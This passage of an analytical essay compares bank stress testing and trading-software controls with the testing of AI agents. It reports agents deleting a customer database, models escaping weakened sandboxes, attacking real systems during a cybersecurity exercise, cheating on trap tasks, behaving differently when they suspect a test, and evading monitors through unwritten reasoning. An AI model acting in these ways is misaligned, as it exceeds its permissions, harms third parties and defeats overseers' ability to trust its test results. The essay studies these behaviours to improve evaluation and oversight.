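| Refitted, with credit scores, local unemployment and other additions | Second quarter of 2007 | About 3.7 per cent |

OFHEO's version produced its warning in the quarter of the takeover. The last row makes the alternative look slightly better than it should, because the researchers chose the additions after they knew what had gone wrong, but refitting a model on recent data requires no hindsight.

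The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO based it on house prices in Texas and nearby states between 1984 and 1993, because the law told it to look for the worst regional losses on record. Prices fell by 11 per cent from their peak in the scenario, compared with almost 18 per cent in the real bust. Frame and colleagues rightly don't blame OFHEO much for that, because a test severe enough to cover every conceivable crash would require so much capital that lending would suffer. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the scenario rose by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default.

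The test covered only the loans the companies already had and assumed that they would make no new ones. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Even with a better model and the real path of house prices, the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which is an implausible result. Congress's audit office had considered the omission in 2002 and advised against including new loans, because assumptions about them would be speculative. An agent test has the same gap if it covers the tools and permissions an agent has on release day but not those that customers will add in the following months.

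Disclosure rules and politics both discouraged OFHEO from changing the model, though Frame and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. By law, anyone with the data had to be able to reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation, and any significant change had to go through public comment. The companies could work out their requirement in advance, and the test became a compliance exercise. They were also among the most powerful lobbyists in Washington, and Congress controlled OFHEO's budget. The procedure didn't prevent all changes, since OFHEO issued technical amendments in 2006.

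### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, before its first supervisory stress test, which was due in 2024. Its parent company had passed $100 billion in average assets in 2021. Under rules that regulators had loosened in 2019, a bank of that size took the test only every other year and had a long transition before the first one. The Federal Reserve published its own account of the case in April 2023, as *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*.

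An earlier test might well have made the bank look safe. While interest rates were near zero, it had put a large share of its customers' deposits into long-dated bonds. When rates rise, investors pay less for old bonds that pay little interest. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions with short-term rates at or near zero, as in most recent recessions. Long-dated bonds tend to hold their value or gain in such a scenario. Instead, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 per cent by early 2023.

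Adding a scenario with rising rates would have improved the test, but perhaps not enough to catch the problem. Higher rates also increase what a bank earns on its loans, so a model may project better profits. Accounting rules let banks ignore price falls on bonds they intend to keep. The supervisory test also measures capital, whereas Silicon Valley Bank ran out of cash. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning. To catch the problem, a scenario would have needed to combine higher rates with mass withdrawals.

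The bank's internal tests did find problems. The bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet withdrawals, and switched to less conservative assumptions. Its interest-rate model had repeatedly shown more risk than the bank's limits allowed. In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank hadn't sold any bonds. As with JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, the people who wanted a lower number could change how the bank calculated it.

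The Federal Reserve responded by widening its range of scenarios. In October 2023, Barr announced exploratory scenarios for 2024, in addition to the one that sets capital requirements (ABA Banking Journal's *Barr* (2023)). Debate over the bank's failure continues. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, said in September 2025 that the Federal Reserve was reviewing it again, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

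### Whether banks should see the test

For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress test models from the banks. In December 2024, banking groups sued for more transparency and a say in how it designed the test. Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors* shows that the two sides paused the case in May 2025 because the Federal Reserve was addressing the complaints. That October, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models, the rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios, and to take public comment on all of them.

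The case for publishing is serious. The formula determines how much capital a bank needs, which affects how much it can lend, but because the formula is secret, the bank can't find and report errors in it. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and was one of the plaintiffs, argues that a published test can still change every year and that worries about gaming are "misplaced or significantly overstated".

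In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that disclosure would turn the stress test into "an ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". Some lawmakers agreed. Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* describes their letter, which quoted the Federal Reserve's earlier view that full disclosure would let banks improve their results "without materially changing their risk profile".

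Suppose the published model projects losses of 6 per cent on office loans and 4 per cent on hotel loans, but hotel loans would actually lose 8 per cent. A bank that moves $10 billion from office loans to hotel loans reduces its projected loss by $200 million and increases its likely real loss by the same amount. Every other bank can read the same model, and if they all buy hotel loans, the error weakens the whole banking system.

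*DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST), cites a 2017 study by a US Treasury research office, which found that banks' loan losses in the harshest scenario could be predicted almost perfectly from their losses in a milder one. Banks could therefore already guess a good deal, and secrecy gave less protection than its defenders hoped. There seems to be no good evidence of how much gaming goes on. Even the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac study shows mainly that a published test became outdated, not that the companies exploited it.

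Delay became visible before gaming did. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the frozen buffers outdated and the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020. New results would therefore probably have lowered the average buffer, so the freeze didn't clearly favour the banks.

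The Federal Reserve approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. These details come from 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report that also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official. Appel would stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

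I think Appel has identified the real conflict. It is hard for one test both to set a number that costs a company money and to search for unknown weaknesses. The number has to be predictable and open to appeal, while the search works better when the company can't prepare for it.

### Writing scenarios for agents

An AI developer could run two kinds of test. One would use a fixed set of scenarios with published thresholds, which would show whether version 5.2 is better than 5.1. The other would change with every release, so its writers could target weaknesses they suspected. An essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) gives a banking example of the second kind. When people began working from home, loans on city-centre offices became much riskier, and a supervisor could design a scenario to test those loans. Similarly, after an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, a tester could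 have prepared a dozen scenarios with stray access keys and backups within the agent's reach for the next model.

Who writes the changing scenarios matters more than how many there are. OFHEO had to follow a formula set by statute, and Silicon Valley Bank let the people it was testing adjust the assumptions. For an agent, the people outside the training team who keep the sealed tests should be able to add scenarios without anyone's agreement. It would also help to ask what customers plan to connect next, even though the answers will be partly guesswork. Congress's auditors rejected guesswork about new mortgages, and OFHEO's test then ignored the loans that did most of the damage.

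The simulations also need refitting. If a developer built its simulated users from conversations in 2025, when people approved each command, those users won't behave like people who now leave an agent running overnight.

Developers shouldn't see the changing scenarios beforehand, since training on them would be much easier than the trading a bank has to do to game its test. The banks' argument about accuracy still applies, though, because testers make mistakes too, and a faulty scoring script could block the release of a good model. The developer could receive the full records of every failure afterwards, with a right to contest them before an independent reviewer.

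Graded consequences, like banks' capital buffers, would also suit agent tests better than pass or fail. A bank with larger projected losses needs more capital, but it stays open. An agent that did more damage in its scenarios could launch with fewer permissions, such as no ability to delete anything that lacks a backup. Averaging two years of results would be a mistake for agents, though it makes sense for a bank whose loans change slowly. A new model can have a fault that its predecessor never had, and averaging their results would halve the fault's measured effect.

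### Working back from a deleted database

Every test described so far required someone to guess what would go wrong in the world. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $16 billion of shareholders' equity and about $90 billion of bonds that it planned to keep. Those bonds lost roughly 6 per cent of their value, or $5.4 billion, for each percentage point that interest rates rose, so a rise of about three points would wipe out the equity. The bank could have done this calculation without forecasting rates, and then considered whether such a rise was plausible.

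For an agent, the tester might start from a failure in which a customer has lost its live database and every backup, and no person approved the deletion. The tester then works back to the causes. The agent must have found a key that can delete both, and the system must have accepted the command without requiring anyone to confirm it. The agent probably also had a reason to delete, such as a misleading error message that made the database look like a broken test copy.

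The tester builds a simulated company whose backups the key can reach, then switches the other three conditions on and off, which gives eight combinations. Running each combination 200 times makes 1,600 runs in total. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Conditions | Deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Key, misleading error, no confirmation | 12 |
| Key, no misleading error, no confirmation | 1 |
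| Each of the other six combinations | 0 |

The tester also needs to know how often each situation arises. Suppose the developer's records suggest that one real run in 500,000 meets all the conditions in the first row, and one in 20,000 meets those in the second. At ten million runs a day, the first situation comes up 20 times and causes 1.2 losses, while the second comes up 500 times and causes 2.5. The second does more harm overall because it is so much more common, even though the first is more likely to cause a loss each time it comes up. The second situation's loss rate is a very rough estimate, since it is based on a single deletion in 200 runs, and the tester should run many more.

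Together, the two sets of conditions lead to 3.7 destroyed databases a day. A test of a million ordinary runs would still have found nothing about 69 per cent of the time, because only about 52 of those runs would have met either set of conditions.

Now suppose the developer adds a confirmation step that the agent can't switch off. The developer would need about 1,560 clean runs in these two situations, mixed in their real proportions, to be 95 per cent confident of less than one loss a day. Testing on ordinary tasks would take 30 million clean runs. The reduction depends on the estimates of how often the two situations arise, which the developer could check by counting the sessions that contain a working key. It also depends on the simulated company being realistic enough that the agent treats it as real.

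It also assumes that nothing else could lead to the same failure. The tester therefore starts again from the lost database and looks for ways it could happen with the confirmation step in place. The agent might describe the deletion as routine cleaning, and a busy user might approve it. Or the agent might find a second tool that deletes files without requiring confirmation. Anthropic's monitoring had already detected its model working around broken permission checks and overstating what users had authorised, so the tester would have good reason to test both routes.

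## Scenario tests on agents that may recognise a test

A tester learns little from a simulated company unless the agent behaves there as it would at a real one. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rarely misbehaved in Anthropic's sandbox tests. But Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity showed that it treated situations as tests, and acted on that, more often than other recent Claude models did. Test awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being evaluated, makes a good result harder to interpret.

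### How an automated audit runs

People would take too long to write and act out thousands of scenarios, so AI models do most of it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how this works in Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025. An auditor model simulates everything that the model under test (the target) interacts with, and a judge model grades the transcript.

The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to look for. For a case like PocketOS, the seed might be an instruction to find out whether the target, while repairing a failed upload, will use a key that nobody offered it. The auditor writes a request from an invented engineer. When the target asks for a list of files, the auditor makes one up and includes a key. The database is invented too, and if the target deletes it, the auditor replies that it is gone.

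Normally the auditor can also return to an earlier point and try another approach, which helps it find failures but makes them harder to count. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore switched this feature off and limited each audit to 30 auditor turns. It started from the 181 seeds supplied with Petri 2.0, dropped 32 unsuitable ones and drew a random 50 from the rest for some experiments. For coding agents it used only the 12 seeds that fitted best, plus a reworded version of each, so even a thousand runs would cover only 12 situations.

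The choice of auditor also affects the results. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the behaviour an auditor draws out can depend on the background material it receives. A developer comparing two releases should therefore keep the auditor, its material and the judge the same, or rerun the tests on both releases if any of them changes. JPMorgan's reviewers skipped that kind of comparison when the bank changed its value-at-risk model.

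### The weakened sandbox

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. A similar failure occurred at PocketOS, where the agent used a key it had come across. This kind of misbehaviour is easier to grade than most, because testers can check a log of the agent's commands to see whether it happened.

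The fall from 39 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. Even with 200 scenarios per model, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 7 points on the old figure and 2.4 on the new one. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent would be statistically significant only if Anthropic had run about 60,000 scenarios on each model. For practical purposes, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did equally well.

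Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The rating had been "very low" until August, when Anthropic raised it because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### How researchers measure suspicion

Some test awareness appears in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, where it may remark that the task looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes this from awareness that the model does not write down. Researchers look for the unwritten kind in the model's activations, the numbers its network calculates as it works.

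A common detector is the linear probe, which works much like a credit score with activations as its inputs. Researchers choose the weights that best separate known tests from known real conversations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that such probes can distinguish the two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a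 concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results for several models. The figure for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, comes from *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology).

| Model | Tester | What counted as awareness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, before release | AISI | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
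| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Same | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Same | 35% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | Same | 32% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because a careful model might consider the possibility of a test in nearly every run and act on it in fewer than half. The figures also come from different tests, so neither can replace the other.

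### What a suspicious model's good result is worth

Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share s of its runs. If it misbehaves at rate a when it is suspicious and at rate b when it isn't, the tester observes

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

The tester knows r and perhaps s, but not a or b. If r is 3.1 per cent and s is 96 per cent, the agent could misbehave in anywhere from 0 to about 78 per cent of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If s is 43 per cent, the upper limit is only 5.4 per cent. Frequent suspicion therefore limits what a tester can conclude from a low r, severely at 96 per cent, but it doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour.

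The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the improvement since Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved 39 per cent of the time when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did, 43 per cent awareness would have produced misbehaviour in about 22 per cent of the sandbox scenarios. Suspicion could then explain only about half of the fall to 3.1 per cent. At 96 per cent awareness, the rate would have been 1.6 per cent, and suspicion could explain the whole fall. Both estimates use an awareness rate from a different test, and they ignore the awareness of Mythos 5, which Anthropic called significant and "not always verbalized". Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox with somewhat less awareness in the audit, which is mild evidence that training produced much of the improvement.

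AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with the other runs doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the two groups contain different scenarios. Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose most in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information, which also offer the most temptation to misbehave. To separate the effect of suspicion from that of the scenario, researchers have to change the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

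### Experiments that raise or suppress awareness

One simple experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the general-use configuration of the same model, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

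In work that peralice calls very tentative, a single sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that peralice ran for comparison. Across a wider set of trap tasks, it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Yet peralice's impression was that the two models lied and exploited weak scoring about equally often. A developer who looked only at the trap tasks would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was much more honest.

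If a model already suspects a test in nearly every run of this kind of experiment, an extra sentence can't make it much more suspicious, and researchers might mistake a small effect for evidence that suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. They then have to reduce the model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's activations while it works.

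*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered reasoning models and found that their test awareness affected how readily they complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) shifted a model's output towards what it would produce in real use. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in its own models, Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. The effect therefore occurs in several models, but its size varies too much for a standard correction.

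cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 reports how common awareness was but gives little or no estimate of which way it changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That is a fair criticism, because the missing estimate is the one a reader needs to interpret the 3.1 per cent. Anthropic could run each scenario with and without suppression and publish both rates. If the rate is near 3 per cent, about 2,200 runs under each condition would measure the difference to within one percentage point, provided the runs were independent.

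*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A bank's validators would do the same if they thought the data were unusable, but a developer with a launch date needs a rule for what happens next. Under the 2011 US bank guidance, the lack of a reliable assessment would be a reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

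### When a model decides that nobody is real

So far, suspicion of a test has made agents look safer than they are, but it can also make them more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent.

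To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

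A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, so the test may understate how dishonest it would be in real use. If a scenario lets the model harm people and it thinks they are fictional, it has less reason to hold back, and the test may overstate the harm. Because the direction of the error depends on the scenario, a tester can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to every result.

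AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model thought it was in a simulation. They are right, because the model may believe this when its actions have real effects. Anthropic reported four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. When an agent suspects a test, a failure should therefore count nearly in full, while a pass should count for less.

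### Examining a bank or validating its model

A credit score is calculated the same way for a validator's test data as for today's applicants, but a bank's managers know when the bank is being examined. The court-appointed examiner of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy reported in 2010 that the bank had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of quarters in 2008. This made Lehman look less indebted on the dates when it had to report its borrowing.

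Because a bank can prepare for an examination, supervisors rely on evidence that it could not prepare for them. They read records that staff wrote for other purposes, use averages over a whole quarter, and keep examiners at the largest banks all year. Similarly, if an agent recognises tests, logs of its ordinary work deserve more trust than equally clean results from trap tasks.

Testing an agent differs from examining a firm in two ways. First, an examiner can interview a trader, and the answers are useful partly because lying carries a penalty. Mythos 5's answers about who would get hurt predicted its actions poorly. Second, Lehman's managers had a motive to look good, but an agent can behave differently in a test without wanting to deceive anyone. If its developer rewarded careful behaviour in thousands of tasks that all looked like tests, the agent may have learned to be careful when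 a task looks like a test, which is closer to overfitting than to concealment.

A developer can run the same agent through the same scenario a thousand times, change only whether it suspects a test, and measure the difference. No examiner could do this with Lehman, because nobody can replay the second quarter of 2008 without the reporting date. Validation therefore has better tools than bank examination for finding out how misleading a clean result is, though bank examination is the better guide to how far to trust one.

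### More realistic scenarios

An auditor that invents a whole company tends to produce contrived plots and contradictions, which the target can notice. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to avoid this by starting each scenario with the transcript of a real, harmless coding session, after which the auditor takes over for several turns. Other researchers give the auditor real codebases to draw on, and OpenAI's replay of past conversations starts from what users wrote.

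Giving a scenario a real beginning helps, but the auditor still has to invent the moment of temptation, which is where suspicion matters most. Some real dangers also look artificial. A working key left in the code, with the live database and every backup within reach, resembles a tester's trap. An agent that had seen many such traps in training might have taken the PocketOS situation for another one. More realistic scenarios can't remove that ambiguity, so developers also need agents that behave the same way whatever they suspect. Anthropic asks for this in its document on Claude's intended values, which allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real.

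Realistic tests can also harm people. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and some agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened internet controls, and added monitoring during tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work by October. The changes were sensible, but restricted internet access gives an agent one more clue that it is in a test.

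### Reading the model's internals

Probes and steering don't require a perfect simulation, but they need a reliable way to recognise awareness. Researchers usually build one from examples already labelled as tests or real use. Many benchmarks have a distinctive layout, so a probe may learn to detect the layout instead of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also argues from experiments on open models that the term covers several abilities, so there may be no single thing for a probe to detect.

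Steering results can also be ambiguous. If a model becomes more deceptive when researchers suppress an activation pattern linked to test awareness, the cause may be reduced awareness or general damage to the model's judgement. Researchers can check this by pushing the activations equally hard in random directions. If deception rises just as much, reduced awareness was probably not the cause.

Even a developer with full access to a model can miss some cases in which it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Most outside reviewers lack full access and have to rely on the developer's readings. A supervisor who could ask for those readings and choose the scenarios could check a launch much more effectively than one who could only talk to the model.

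### Monitoring after release

Developers don't have to simulate anything in live use. The Institute for Security and Technology wants them to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This is good advice for common misbehaviour, because a few days of use will produce more evidence than any audit.

However, monitoring depends on noticing the harm, which is getting harder. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

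A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning will therefore see less of how the model reaches its answers.

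AISI also instructed models to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 per cent of runs. Of its attempts, 45 per cent succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions. Because AISI had told the model to escape, the 45 per cent figure measures how well the monitor works, not how often an agent would try to escape. A developer could use it to estimate the total number of incidents in live use from the number detected. For example, if a monitor catches 55 per cent of a certain kind of incident, 11 detections suggest about 20 incidents.

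Test awareness is still a problem after release, because models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. To check for this, a developer can compare periods of heavier and lighter monitoring, but some customers will have less protection during the lighter periods.

Old records can help find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. After the four incidents with misconfigured internet access, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of such access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A bank examiner would value this kind of evidence because the agents produced the records before anyone planned the search, but the review took place after the agents had reached the open internet.

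## Knight Capital's trading software and the rules for testing automated trading

Trading software is the closest thing in finance to an AI agent because, unlike a credit-scoring model, it places orders itself. Regulators' rules for this software include requirements that bank model guidance lacks, such as limits on what the software can do and a way to stop it immediately.

The best-documented failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

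### One server out of eight

Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as five orders for 200. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part from the first day.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything switched it on.

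From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

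Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected when a customer's order was complete but didn't pass this information to the router, which kept sending orders. The router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

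Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because Power Peg was still on those servers too. AI developers also rely on returning to an earlier version when a release goes wrong. Knight's experience suggests that they should test a rollback in advance, with the tools and instructions that customers currently use.

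Knight's trades also meant that some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while some got better ones. During those 45 minutes, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in the shares of 37 companies, and the price of each company's shares moved by more than 10 per cent.

### The missing controls

The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight could also have prevented it by treating the emails as alerts. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when it should.

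Once the orders began, Knight needed limits that didn't depend on someone noticing the problem. Even a generous cap of 100 outgoing orders per customer order would have limited the router to 21,200 outgoing orders for the 212 customer orders involved. Knight did limit how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but that limit didn't apply to these customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

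The unexplained trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The final position, counting both purchases and sales, was $6.65 billion, so it grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have halted the trading almost immediately.

Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show trading limits or raise alarms, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, and they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

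Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one desk accidentally left test data in a live system, which used it to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. An AI developer that trains an agent on one past accident also risks overlooking other possible failures.

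### Would validation have found the fault?

Validating Knight's new code alone would probably have missed the fault. The code worked on every server that had it and would presumably have passed a backtest on old orders, but the fault was on the server that didn't have it. Similarly, JPMorgan's error was in the spreadsheet, not in the intended formula.

A validator who tested the live installation could have found the fault by sending one small order with the flag through each server. If the system instead assigned orders to servers at random, 20 test orders would have had a 93 per cent chance of reaching the faulty one at least once. The equivalent test for an AI agent covers the finished product with its actual tools, permissions and safety filters, as well as the model.

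Bank guidance would not have required any of this. Knight was a broker, and its router was rule-based software of a kind that SR 26-2 excludes from its definition of a model.

When Knight reviewed its controls before the failure, its staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete and omitted one trading desk until July 2012. AI agent developers could make the same mistake by testing every existing safeguard without looking for harmful actions that no safeguard covers.

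### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule that addressed most of these problems. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers with direct access to the markets. They must have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Each year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

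The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and it began to apply to Knight in July 2011. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A chief executive's signature is therefore weak evidence that a company's limits work unless someone has tested them.

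The rule requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over its financial limits, so a customer's trading program can't raise them. An AI agent's spending limit should also be in a system that the agent can't edit. If the limit is only written in the agent's instructions, it works only if the agent follows them.

### The EU's testing standard

The EU's rules contain much more about testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms.

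Before an algorithm goes live, the firm tests it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an "unintended manner" or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm also limits how many securities the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues it can use.

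Once the algorithm is running, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor it. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle disables the system until a designated person switches it back on. The firm must also have a kill function that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders. Using it early would have prevented many of Knight's trades, but it could not have reversed those already completed.

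Every year the risk team writes a validation report, which internal audit checks and senior management approves. The firm must correct any deficiencies. The annual stress test uses twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It also covers the firm's controls, so it could expose a monitoring screen that lags in heavy trading, as Knight's did.

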